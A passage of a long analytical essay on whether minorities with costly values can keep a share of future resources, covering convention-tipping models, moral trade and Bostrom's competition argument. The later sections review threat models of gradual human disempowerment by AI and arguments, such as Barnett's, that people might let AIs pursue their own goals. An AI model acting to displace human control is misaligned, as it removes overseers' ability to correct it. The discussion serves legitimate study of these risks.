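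The holders of a costly value are likely to be pushing against the majority's leanings. Changing the name of a face costs nothing once everyone has changed it, whereas someone who gives up Sunday trading loses a day's income every week. Suppose that matching the person you meet is worth 1, failing to match is worth 0, and the new behaviour has an extra cost *c*. If a fraction *p* of the people you meet have adopted it, adopting it yourself pays only if

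*p* − *c* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > (1 + *c*)/2

With no cost, you would switch when more than half of the people you meet have done so. With a cost of 0.2, you would wait for 60%. With a cost of 1 or more, you wouldn't switch just to fit in, even if everyone else had, so the minority would have to persuade you that the value was worth adopting anyway. Centola and colleagues found in their model that a bias towards the old convention raised the threshold only slightly. A cost that continues after people switch could be a bigger obstacle.

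### Thresholds and very small shares

The Amish share of 0.12% would have to grow about 80-fold to reach the 10% in the model by Xie and colleagues, and about 200-fold to reach 25%. A group that makes up one person in 21,000 would have to increase its share about 5,000-fold to reach 25%. Neither experiment tested minorities this small. In a group of 48 agents, even one committed agent is 2%.

Some models allow tiny minorities to win. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) simulated conversations in which 327 people tried to agree on a name, using records of who met whom at a French high school. A single person committed to a new name, 0.3% of the total, converted everyone in 95% of the simulations. This happened only when the other people were somewhat stubborn, so that a group that could agree on a name did so about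 a third of the time. People who had heard both names then tended to keep both in mind, which gave the new name time to spread. When groups always agreed if they could, a single committed person failed to convert the others. When groups agreed even less often than a third of the time, committed minorities of 3% spread their name widely but didn't displace the old one.

A committed minority can also make up for its small numbers by talking more. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) studies a version of the model in which only listeners change their minds. If the committed people talk as much as everyone else, they need to be about 7% of the population. If they are the most talkative people, about 0.1% is enough in theory. Given how talkativeness is distributed in that model, this 0.1% does about 7% of all the talking, so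 the minority still needs roughly the same share of the conversation.

The Amish seem unlikely to account for even 0.12% of the national conversation. They accept converts, but joining means learning a new way of life, and Anderson found only 154 people who had done so in the past 70 or 80 years. The Amish population grew by more than 10,000 in the last year alone.

The Amish make up a much larger share of the population in some places. About 45,000 live in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, according to Infobae's *Más amish se vacunan contra el sarampión* (2026). The county has a little over half a million people, so the Amish are 8% or 9% of its population, close to the 10% threshold. Similarly, 1,000 committed people are only 0.1% of a population of a million, but 25% of a town of 4,000. If they all moved there, they might change what the town does, just as otters concentrated on one stretch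 of coast can maintain a kelp forest.

Clustering also has a drawback, because people who live together mostly talk to each other. Mistry and colleagues ran their model on a network of 1,222 American political blogs, where nearly all links stayed within a liberal or a conservative community. A randomly chosen committed minority from one side had to make up 15% of the network to convert the rest. When the researchers rewired the links at random, which broke up the two communities, about 9% was enough. When the committed minority was made up of the most active blogs, the threshold was 5% with the communities intact and 0.9% without them.

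Clustering matters in a different way for behaviour that people adopt only after seeing several acquaintances do it. If 1,000 adopters are scattered among a million people, hardly anyone knows two of them, but if they live in one town, many of their neighbours know several. *Not by transmission alone* describes clusters as helping this kind of behaviour spread but trapping simple information, which can spread after a single contact.

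A minority might get the benefits of both by gathering first and spreading out later. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed people who moved around among neighbours who copied whatever behaviour was most common near them. In many of their set-ups, the whole population adopted the minority's behaviour if the simulation ran long enough, and more movement made this happen much faster. But the committed people in the simulation never changed their minds, however long they mixed with the majority, whereas real people who leave a close community often do.

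The Amish of Lancaster County shop at the same markets as their neighbours and do business with them, but the neighbours haven't adopted Amish customs such as travelling by buggy. The majority can also influence the minority. During a measles outbreak in 2026, some previously unvaccinated Amish and Mennonite families decided to get the vaccine, and *As a historic measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports about 450 measles shots in these communities. Contact gives a minority a chance to persuade the majority, but it also weakens the isolation that may have preserved the minority's values.

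### Arrangements that cannot be undone

A group can grow, benefit from new conditions or win converts only if the majority hasn't made its arrangements permanent. The Amish can found 43 settlements in a year because other people are willing to sell them land. If all land belonged to people who would never sell, or if the law fixed each community's numbers forever, a high birth rate would only crowd their existing settlements.

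The red squirrels recovered because lawmakers were free to protect an animal that people had long persecuted. Similarly, a minority can convert a majority only if people in the majority can still change their minds. In the naming models, even a minority of 49% would convert nobody if the majority were as committed to the old name as the minority is to the new one.

Some permanent arrangements could be generous, like the comfortable but powerless future that Nesov expects for humanity. A permanent guarantee might protect a small group far better than a court ruling like *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the Supreme Court could overturn, leaving the Amish without their exemption. But if the guarantee also fixes the group's share forever, the group cannot expand. The chance *q* is then zero, so the niche has no value as an option, however long it lasts.

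## How much a small share of resources can achieve

Some groups would have little reason to mind a guarantee that fixed their share of the world's resources forever. An order of monks that wants one quiet monastery needs a building and some land, and a thousand times as much land would hardly help it. But a group that wants there to be as many happy people as possible would always have a use for more resources.

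### Linear and bounded values

The monks have a *bounded value*, one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. Keeping humanity alive on Earth is also a bounded value, since it takes only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The group that wants as many happy people as possible has a *linear value*, meaning that doubling the resources always doubles what they achieve.

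Let *x* be a group's share of all the resources that anyone could ever use. A linear value then achieves a fraction *x* of its maximum. A simple formula for a bounded value is

fraction achieved = *x* / (*x* + *k*)

where *k* is the share that would get the group halfway to its maximum. If *k* is one billionth, the results are:

| Share of all resources | Linear value achieves | Bounded value achieves |
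|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000000001% | 0.1% |

One way to interpret these percentages, used in *No Easy Eutopia* by Forethought (a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-run future), is to ask which gambles a group would accept. Suppose each group can either keep a guaranteed one millionth of all resources or take a gamble in which it gets everything or goes extinct. The linear group would gamble at any chance of winning above one in a million, while the bounded group would need a chance above 99.9%.

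*No Easy Eutopia* estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, five times the number on which Greenblatt's figures are based. One millionth of them is 20,000 galaxies. The linear group could fill these with happy people and still achieve only a millionth of what it wanted. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the essay with the philosopher William MacAskill, warned in a 2026 online Q&A (the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*) that such fractions can make a future sound barren. The happiness in those 20,000 galaxies could far exceed all that people have enjoyed so far.

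### Values that are harder to satisfy than they look

Many people would be delighted with what *No Easy Eutopia* calls a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live freely and at peace, on Earth or beyond it. One solar system could hold this utopia, and about 10²² stars are within reach. But the essay argues that few plausible moral views are so easy to satisfy.

Some people care about the total happiness in the universe, even if they think each addition matters less than the last. Suppose that distant civilisations have already produced as much happiness as humanity could with everything in its reach. By the formula above, a human group with a one-millionth share of our resources would then add only about two millionths of what all our resources could add. Although the value is bounded, the group adds so little because the distant civilisations have already raised total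 happiness past the level where small additions matter a lot.

Other people care about harm as well as happiness. If one happy solar system gives them more than half the value of the best possible future, and they count harms separately on the same scale, then one miserable solar system among 10²² subtracts more than half of that best possible value. A small share of resources can supply all the happiness such a group wants, but to prevent harm the group also needs a say in what everyone else does.

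The group could avoid this problem by subtracting the harms from the benefits before applying the formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that a tiny change in the balance of a vast universe could then turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one. The commenter OscarD suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. Replying below *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, MacAskill agreed that this would solve the problem but thought such a view would probably favour humanity's early extinction, among other difficulties.

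These objections are about which moral theory is correct, but a group in a niche may only want its own life to go on. In the 2026 discussion, Moorhouse accepted that someone could coherently be content if their own "neck of the woods" was as they wanted and nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere. He thought the essays made such views harder to defend than they first appear, though "not totally doomed".

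Some aims can be fully achieved, but not with a small share of resources. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of wanting to be the richest person in the world. The richest person needs no more money for this aim, but everyone else who shares it still wants more.

### Buying what others hardly want

A group with a linear value may be able to achieve more than its share by trading. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Museums keep some, and some owners are too attached to theirs to sell. He could still buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. He would do much worse if a billionaire wanted the same coins.

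People can also trade for moral reasons. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves both parties thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For instance, someone who cares about litter might agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering.

*Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to the distant future. If most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority of utilitarians wants the largest possible total of happiness, the majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy. Each side would then have a future close to the best possible by its own standards, even if the utilitarians started with very little. Groups could also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources, how willing they are to take risks,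 or how much they prefer planets like Earth.

This works so well because the majority has almost no use for the other galaxies. It would work less well if many people wanted to collect galaxies for their own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take this possibility seriously in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*. Very rich people may satisfy all their bounded wishes and then spend the rest of their wealth on their linear wishes, which needn't be altruistic.

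### Serving two values with the same resources

Two groups can sometimes both benefit from the same resources. Suppose one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom. If each spends half the resources on its own project, each achieves half of what it could with all of them. If they instead pool the resources to create people who are both very blissful and very wise, each might achieve 90%. *Convergence and Compromise* calls such values *resource-compatible*.

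Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that if two equal groups have values that are linear in resources, pooling their resources on a single design can at most double what each achieves, because each could already achieve half as much alone. A hundred equal groups could each gain a hundredfold only if a single design were nearly perfect for all of them.

Groups that seem similar may gain the least from making deals with each other. Two religions might both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, so no act of worship would satisfy both. Either religion might find it easier to make a deal with environmentalists than with the other.

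A small minority has more room to gain, but it has to be able to pay. Imagine that the majority runs huge numbers of conscious computer programs and is indifferent to their welfare, which is all the minority cares about. Both values are linear. Suppose that treating the programs well would reduce what the majority achieves by 0.1%, and would give the minority half of what it could achieve if it owned everything. The minority pays by handing over its own resources:

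| Minority's share of resources | Programs whose good treatment it can pay for | Minority achieves with trade | Minority achieves without trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | all | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 0.0000001% |

Trade lets the minority achieve 500 times as much with its resources. But below a share of 0.1%, if its share falls tenfold, so does what it can achieve. These are the best terms of trade the minority could get, since the majority only breaks even.

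The 500 is the minority's benefit (50%) divided by the majority's loss (0.1%). If the majority would instead lose 50% by providing good treatment, the minority would gain nothing by trading. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, linear values will probably often end up in that position, because the best way to serve each one may be so specialised that any compromise between two of them ruins both.

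### Trading from a shrinking share

People who hold a costly value also have the problem that their share of resources keeps falling. In the example, once that share is below 0.1%, the amount of good treatment they can get through trade falls at the same rate. So they should trade early, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do mostly imagine people trading claims to distant resources before anyone has settled them.

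An upload that insists on doing its own thinking can't sell its work for much, because its competitors charge less, but it may still own property that others want. A tolerated group with no enforceable claims can't trade its land, though, if its neighbour can take it. The Puyallup Tribe could negotiate with Washington State over culverts because a court had already ordered the state to repair them, so the tribe had something to give up.

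The buyer also has to keep its side of the bargain for as long as the deal lasts. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts "iron-clad" and find good trades with very little effort. That would help a great deal, but it is a lot to assume. The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had a written veto over the loss of their common land, and Congress overrode it. A group that trades early and then keeps shrinking would depend on a contract with a party that was growing stronger relative to it.

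Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that groups competing for power can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. With a one-in-a-million chance of winning, a linear group would gain as much on average from fighting as from a guaranteed millionth of the resources, ignoring losses from the fight itself. The bounded group in the first table would much prefer the guarantee, which gives it 99.9% of what it wants. But this also weakens its bargaining position, because its chance of winning is worth so little to it that it would accept a guaranteed share of only about one part in 10¹⁵ rather than fight.

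### When everyone cares a little

A value can also receive far more resources than its most devoted holders own if many other people care about it slightly. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person would most like to fill their galaxy with copies of themselves, but also values happy, flourishing civilisations in anyone's galaxy a thousandth as much. If they act separately, everyone makes copies. But if they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

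How much each person gains from the agreement depends heavily on how many people share the concern. If only 500 people cared about civilisations, their agreement would give each of them half as much as making copies would, and if 2,000 did, it would give each twice as much.

But each person would do even better by making copies while everyone else created civilisations. A contract that required all million people to sign would collapse if one person refused. If it required only 90%, many people would hope that enough others would sign without them. Forethought also worries that people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared goal, so that nobody would expect them to contribute. If enough people did this, the attempt to fund the goal would destroy support for it.

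Governments get round this by taxing people, which Forethought currently thinks is the best method. Taxation helps a small minority less, because its taxes may pay for things the majority wants while its own projects go unfunded.

### Threats, bans and concentrated power

Someone who cares strongly about something also gives others a way to threaten them. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob is worse off if he agrees, and may be even worse off if he refuses and Alice carries out the threat. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people with the best values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people like Alice.

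Threats that people carry out could do far more damage than their share of resources suggests. Suppose carrying them out uses 1% of all resources, in the most harmful way possible, and the rest goes to good ends. If harms and benefits count equally, the future is worth 98% of its maximum. If harms count 100 times as much, its value is slightly negative. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats closely, and that people publish little about them because the knowledge could encourage threats.

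A majority can also ban what a minority values. Most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelics, for example, though *Convergence and Compromise* argues that these aren't very harmful to society and that a minority of people value them highly. Such a ban would hurt the minority more than having a small share of resources, because the minority couldn't use any of its resources for what was banned, and gaining more wouldn't help without an exemption.

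Concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone in charge holds a rare value. If one person in a million held such a value, about 8,000 people would hold it today. If a thousand people chosen at random owned everything in equal parts, the chance that any of them held the value would be only 0.1%. OscarD pointed out in 2025 that this concentration would not change the holders' average share. If one of the holders was among the thousand, that person would own a thousandth of everything.

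Without trade, a linear value is equally well served on average whether resources are spread evenly over everyone or held by a thousand people. The bounded value in the first table is much better served when resources are spread evenly. Its holders then have a millionth of the resources and achieve 99.9% of the possible value, whereas if a thousand people hold all the resources, there is a 0.1% chance that the value is almost fully achieved and a 99.9% chance that none of it is. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had meant to make. Moorhouse added that even holders of a linear value might do worse if resources were concentrated, because they would have fewer people to trade with.

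### How large would the minority be?

*Convergence and Compromise* offers a rough guess that altruists might be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population when the bargaining takes place. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, for example, about one in 100 of those with linear preferences would be. The reasoning is that few people today have ambitions on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But as people become richer, many more may develop selfish linear preferences. The essay gives no calculation behind the factor of ten. The estimate also counts people, who might own very unequal amounts of resources.

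*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that moral trade matters only if some people have the right values, others don't, and those who do have significant power, which is perhaps unlikely in its view. In the example of the computer programs, a minority with 0.1% of the resources achieved half of what it wanted, which suggests that a small share could still be "significant". But the compromise in that example required the majority to give up very little, and even then a minority with one millionth of the resources achieved only 0.05% of what it wanted.

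Another criticism in the same response is that the essays leave out futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse said in 2026 that these were left out to keep the argument focused, not because he and MacAskill thought they were very unlikely or worth ignoring.

MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of what it could. He put the figure at less than 1% in *What We Owe the Future*, and raised it partly because of the prospect of trade. Commenting in 2025, Carl Shulman objected to the idea that a good future requires many separate things to go right, because fixing one of them would then still leave nearly all the value lost. MacAskill replied that this depends on how many there are. If the value of the future is the product of five factors, each at half its best level, the result is 3% of the maximum, and perfecting one factor raises it to 6%.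 With 100 such factors, the result would be less than one part in 10³⁰, and doubling it would hardly matter.

A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim for a nearly perfect future if they will probably miss. Moorhouse replied that he hoped the same actions, such as preventing concentrations of power, would usually help improve ordinary futures too.

*Convergence and Compromise* also recommends giving a small share of resources to values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose there are 1,000 groups like the bounded one in the first table, and each receives a millionth of all resources. Together they take 0.1%, and each achieves 99.9% of what it wants. The linear groups lose only 0.1% of what they would otherwise achieve. If each bounded group received a hundredth as much, it would still achieve 91% of what it wants, and the linear groups' loss would fall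 to 0.001%.

These percentages are fractions of different things, so this may be a worse trade than it looks. MacAskill told Shulman it would be a big mistake to assume that going from nothing to the maximum matters equally on every moral view. For someone who thinks a linear value has far more at stake, giving up even 0.1% is a real sacrifice, since it amounts to 20 million galaxies.

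## Is a shrinking share a disaster if nobody dies out?

A group with a linear value can be safe and rich with a millionth of all resources and still leave almost everything it wants undone. Bostrom therefore counts a shrinking share as a disaster even if the group's numbers never fall. The argument has three premises:

1. Rivals end up with resources that the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used.
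2. The eudaemonic agents would have put those resources to much better use.
3. The more resources there are, the bigger the loss.

If all three are true, the survival of a few eudaemonic agents hardly reduces the loss.

This is a complaint about value, namely that the future will contain less good than it could have. A group with a shrinking share can also complain that it has less say over what happens. People often make both complaints together, but one can be justified when the other isn't.

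### What the rivals' resources are worth

Suppose each unit of resources produces 1 unit of value in the group's hands and *w* units in its rivals' hands. Without rivals, the group would use *A* units of resources. With them, it uses *B* and they use *C*. Then

change in value due to the rivals = *B* − *A* + *wC*

Here are some invented cases:

| What the rivals do | *A* | *B* | *C* | *w* | Change in value |
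|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create new wealth, but have no inner life | 100 | 150 | 10,000 | 0 | +50 |
| Take resources the group would have used, and have no inner life | 10,000 | 150 | 9,850 | 0 | −9,850 |
| The same, but their lives are half as good | 10,000 | 150 | 9,850 | 0.5 | −4,925 |
| The same, but their lives are just as good | 10,000 | 150 | 9,850 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but they suffer slightly | 10,000 | 150 | 9,850 | −0.1 | −10,835 |

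The group ends up with about 1.5% of the resources in every row, so we can infer almost nothing from its share about how much value the rivals have added or destroyed.

The top row is the case Bostrom concedes, in which the rivals enlarge the total so much that the group gains. This is plausible for things that rivals make, such as machines and medicines. But nobody makes galaxies, and fast-growing rivals could at best reach a few that slower settlers would miss. Galaxies become unreachable so slowly that a group that set out 1,000 years late would lose only a few hundred of the billions available. So in the very long run, most of what the rivals use would have existed without them.

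Bostrom's first premise also requires that the group would have used those resources itself. An order of monks that wants only one monastery loses nothing when rivals settle other galaxies, because it would have left them empty. The third premise is similarly limited, because the loss keeps growing with the resources only if the group values resources linearly.

The second premise matters most, and it depends on *w*. In Bostrom's bleakest scenarios the rivals have no conscious experience, so *w* is zero. If the rivals have good lives, the loss shrinks and may disappear.

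### Selection between states

Bostrom also doubts that a subsidised niche would last, because states compete with each other. Suppose a state taxes its most productive residents to support people who spend their days on music and friendship, and the tax slows its growth. If the state starts as one of ten equal states and grows by 2% a year while the others grow by 3%, its share of the ten states' combined output falls from 10% to 4% in a century. After 500 years its share is less than 0.1%, though the people it supports might still be half of its population.

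A union of states that paid for the same subsidy would in turn fall behind unions that did not, so Bostrom thinks only a singleton could be a lasting solution.

Bostrom also points out that permanent alliances could protect weaker parties. If the nine faster states kept a promise to defend the slow one's borders, its people could keep their land however little they produced. Once no unclaimed territory remained, the slow state's share of all territory would stop falling too. But a state that has far outgrown its allies needs them less and could gain more by breaking its promise. A permanent alliance would have to be able to restrain its strongest member, and it would then work much like a single government.

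Such an alliance would keep the musicians secure but give them no say over the rest of the world. The faster states could still use their own territory as they liked, so Bostrom's complaint about wasted resources would remain.

### The spread of farming

Competition between societies may have done something like this before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farmers could get more food from the same land, so they supported larger populations. When their growing numbers led them to fight foragers for territory, they tended to win. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Assadi calls this a plausible interpretation of genetic and other evidence.

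Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, since nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future in which competition similarly takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

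The spread of farming is a very good example of the complaint about losing a say in the future. A band of foragers that wanted the old way of life to continue could do little to preserve it, and taking up farming to survive meant abandoning it.

It is much less clear that the world lost value. Early farmers had worse health, but there were more of them, and their descendants include almost everyone alive today. Assadi notes that most people now are wealthy, long-lived and literate compared with nearly everyone who has ever lived. The change might have looked like a disaster after its first thousand years, but it might not look like one today. So an outcome that nobody chose can still turn out well, though one example can't show how often that happens.

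Some foragers, such as the Sentinelese and the other peoples of the Andaman Islands, escaped the competition because farmers couldn't reach them until ships improved. The sea gave them what Assadi calls a *strong defensive advantage*, which lets a community ignore its competitors without losing its territory.

### Could people still choose?

Assadi thinks that a strong defensive advantage is one of three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. The others are a world government and strong coordination among many parties. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, then

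chance of an evolutionary future ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. Someone who gives each condition an even chance should put the risk at 12.5% or more. To get it below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident at each step. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers. The point is that someone has to be quite confident about distant events to dismiss the possibility.

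It is questionable whether competition must win otherwise. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers an economic handicap. Political constitutions and religions have also shaped societies for centuries without obviously being the most competitive options. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. Technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to weed out practices that are inefficient at any one stage, but competition would have more time if progress slowed.

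Still, people have options that Stone Age foragers lacked. If AI systems did most of the work and enforced the laws, they might keep a society's values from drifting. They don't have to be replaced by successors with different values, and engineers could restore an earlier copy of a system if its goals changed. Better lie detection might help leaders trust each other, and jointly built "treaty bots" could enforce their agreements.

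But rivals would have to trust the machines too. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote innocent-looking code for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program could make a detector identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

A group could also put off acting on a value that would put it at a disadvantage. It would compete as hard as anyone until it was out of its rivals' reach, and only then spend its resources on what it cared about. The expansion of the universe might eventually put it out of reach, since groups of galaxies will be completely separated in tens of billions of years. But the group would have to hold the value all that time without acting on it, and competition may change what people want.

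Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind, since it would have no rivals. A world government also might not last, and even one that ruled for a million years before breaking up would have governed for only a tiny part of the Earth's remaining habitable lifetime. If competition really does override most human decisions, Assadi thinks we should be sceptical of our ability to prevent that by making better decisions.

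### Rich but without weight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation to AI without any sudden takeover. Consumers do about 70% of the spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. The economy serves people largely because they have money to spend, and most have money because they can do useful work. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines did all these jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept using people would fall behind those that didn't.

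Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Nearly all production might eventually serve purposes that mean nothing to them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich.

A year earlier, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, had asked for this kind of distinction. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he objected that "disempowerment" was too vague because it could describe a future in which people received less than 1% of world income but lived very well.

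Kulveit and colleagues suggest the Indigenous cultures of North America as a present-day parallel. Modern tools have helped artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, so in some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever. Yet they remain marginal within modern states. The same could happen to human culture as a whole if AIs produced most of what people read and watched.

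People might keep voting, but their votes might come to decide very little if AI systems drafted the laws, advised politicians and ran the police.

Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell, because people could no longer direct resources to ends of their choosing. This combines the complaint that people would have less say with the complaint that the resources might go to something worthless. But we can't infer what the machines would produce just from the fact that people would have less say.

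### From relative to absolute loss

People who are losing only in relative terms could become poor later if they need something in limited supply. Suppose a family spends 20% of its income renting land and energy. Its income grows by 1% a year, but the machine economy bids up the price of land and energy by 3% a year. After 82 years, the same land and energy cost the family's entire income, although that income has more than doubled. Entertainment and medical advice might be almost free by then, but they can't replace food, which takes land and energy to produce.

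David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, expects a delay like this. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he says there might be a long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when that economy has doubled so often that land or power becomes scarce.

A family that owns its land would be safer, because rising prices would increase its wealth. So the outcome depends heavily on whether people own scarce resources and can keep them. Duvenaud doubts that they could, because an acre that houses a few people might be able to run millions of digital minds, and the government could start to see the owners as "criminally decadent". He admits that this is one of the less clear parts of the story, and that people might go on collecting a small income forever.

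People could lose share of total wealth even if their property is secure. Suppose people and AIs both earn 5% a year on their investments, but the AIs reinvest everything while people spend two-fifths of their returns on living well. That spending would halve people's wealth relative to the AIs' every 36 years, even though people's own wealth would double every 23.

Laws to protect people face Bostrom's problem of competition between states. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those whose populations have the least influence. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps and stress that countries need to coordinate.

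### The decline of the aristocracy

Barnett thinks a peaceful loss of human power might not be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class but didn't necessarily become worse off as individuals. The change left most other people better off, and few people now regret it.

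Duvenaud uses the same history as a warning. The English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, and still missed out on most of the new wealth. Duvenaud believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Neither account gives figures, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a declining group keeps its standard of living.

The aristocracy's decline shows that a group can lose influence while the world gains value. But everyone agrees that the lives of the people who gained from industrialisation mattered. In the terms of the earlier table, *w* was about as high for them as for the aristocrats. Bostrom is worried about rivals with no inner life, so he and Barnett could agree about the aristocracy and still disagree about AI.

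Barnett argues that AIs may have interests that matter morally, and that the difference between biological and silicon minds seems arbitrary. Parents generally want their children to become independent and pursue their own goals. On this view, people should let AIs do the same as long as the AIs act peacefully and lawfully, and people could live off their property much as retirees live off their savings.

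This would answer the complaint about value if the AIs had good lives, but Barnett calls a flourishing AI civilisation only a credible possibility. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that handing over the future needn't mean doom but thinks a good result would be extremely hard to achieve, especially if people lost control by accident.

Duvenaud answers that people should keep control and then decide. If they come to believe a civilisation of digital minds would be wonderful, they can create one. Duvenaud thinks it would be strange if the best possible future required people to lose power against their will. Wiblin objects that some things might be valuable whether or not people endorse them, and that AIs' own preferences might also count.

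Keeping control is sensible when nobody knows how much the successors' lives would be worth, since a mistake might be impossible to reverse. But it produces the best outcome only if people judge well. If AIs deserved a large share of resources and people refused to give it to them, human control would leave the world with much less good than it could have had.

### Would everyone lose?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, questions whether humanity as a whole would lose control. If AIs own nothing, all the income from their work goes to the people who own the machines, so the human share of income stays at 100%, though a few people may receive nearly all of it. If AIs do earn wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained. The critique puts the chance of everyone losing power despite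 well-aligned AI at roughly a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Owners might then keep considerable control. A commenter on another post of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that shareholders could still fund art, or fill the world with happy lizards, if they wanted to. People without shares would have no such power, so a small group whose values are expensive to pursue would depend heavily on having at least one member among the owners.

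*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people might be wise to hand decisions over to AIs that share their values. The say test supports part of this argument, since owners whose AIs follow their wishes keep their say even while doing nothing. But a commenter on the critique asked whom a government's AIs would serve. If they served the state in general, perhaps no human would really be in charge. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, a change that citizens and officials would presumably resist.

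*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also denies that delegation alone amounts to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the systems or take back the decisions. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to do so, which could happen even if they survived and prospered.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how they might lose that ability. Public outrage about trivial issues makes human debate look inefficient, so governments delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at governing and eventually cannot challenge the systems that govern them. They keep their votes and formal authority, but the votes no longer affect the outcome. Each step is plausible, but people who noticed the early ones might stop the process.

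In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out resistance such as protest, political conflict and changes of attitude, any of which could slow or reverse the process. In Jedlička's view, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

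Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Duvenaud expects resistance too, but thinks it could backfire. If millions of unemployed people had the time to block roads all day, governments that no longer needed their work might respond by taking away their freedom to protest. Resistance would probably work best early, while governments and companies still depended on people.

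*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, another reply from 2026, points out that the argument assumes today's institutions serve people well enough for such corrections to work. If they already serve people badly, the public has less say to lose but is also less able to defend what remains.

People may also give up what they value without any conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, considers teams of people and AIs whose joint work reflects human values less well than the work people do alone. Such teams could still outcompete people working alone if they are faster or more capable, and more of the work that matters to the economy and culture would then drift away from human values. Everyone involved might keep their job and earn more than before.
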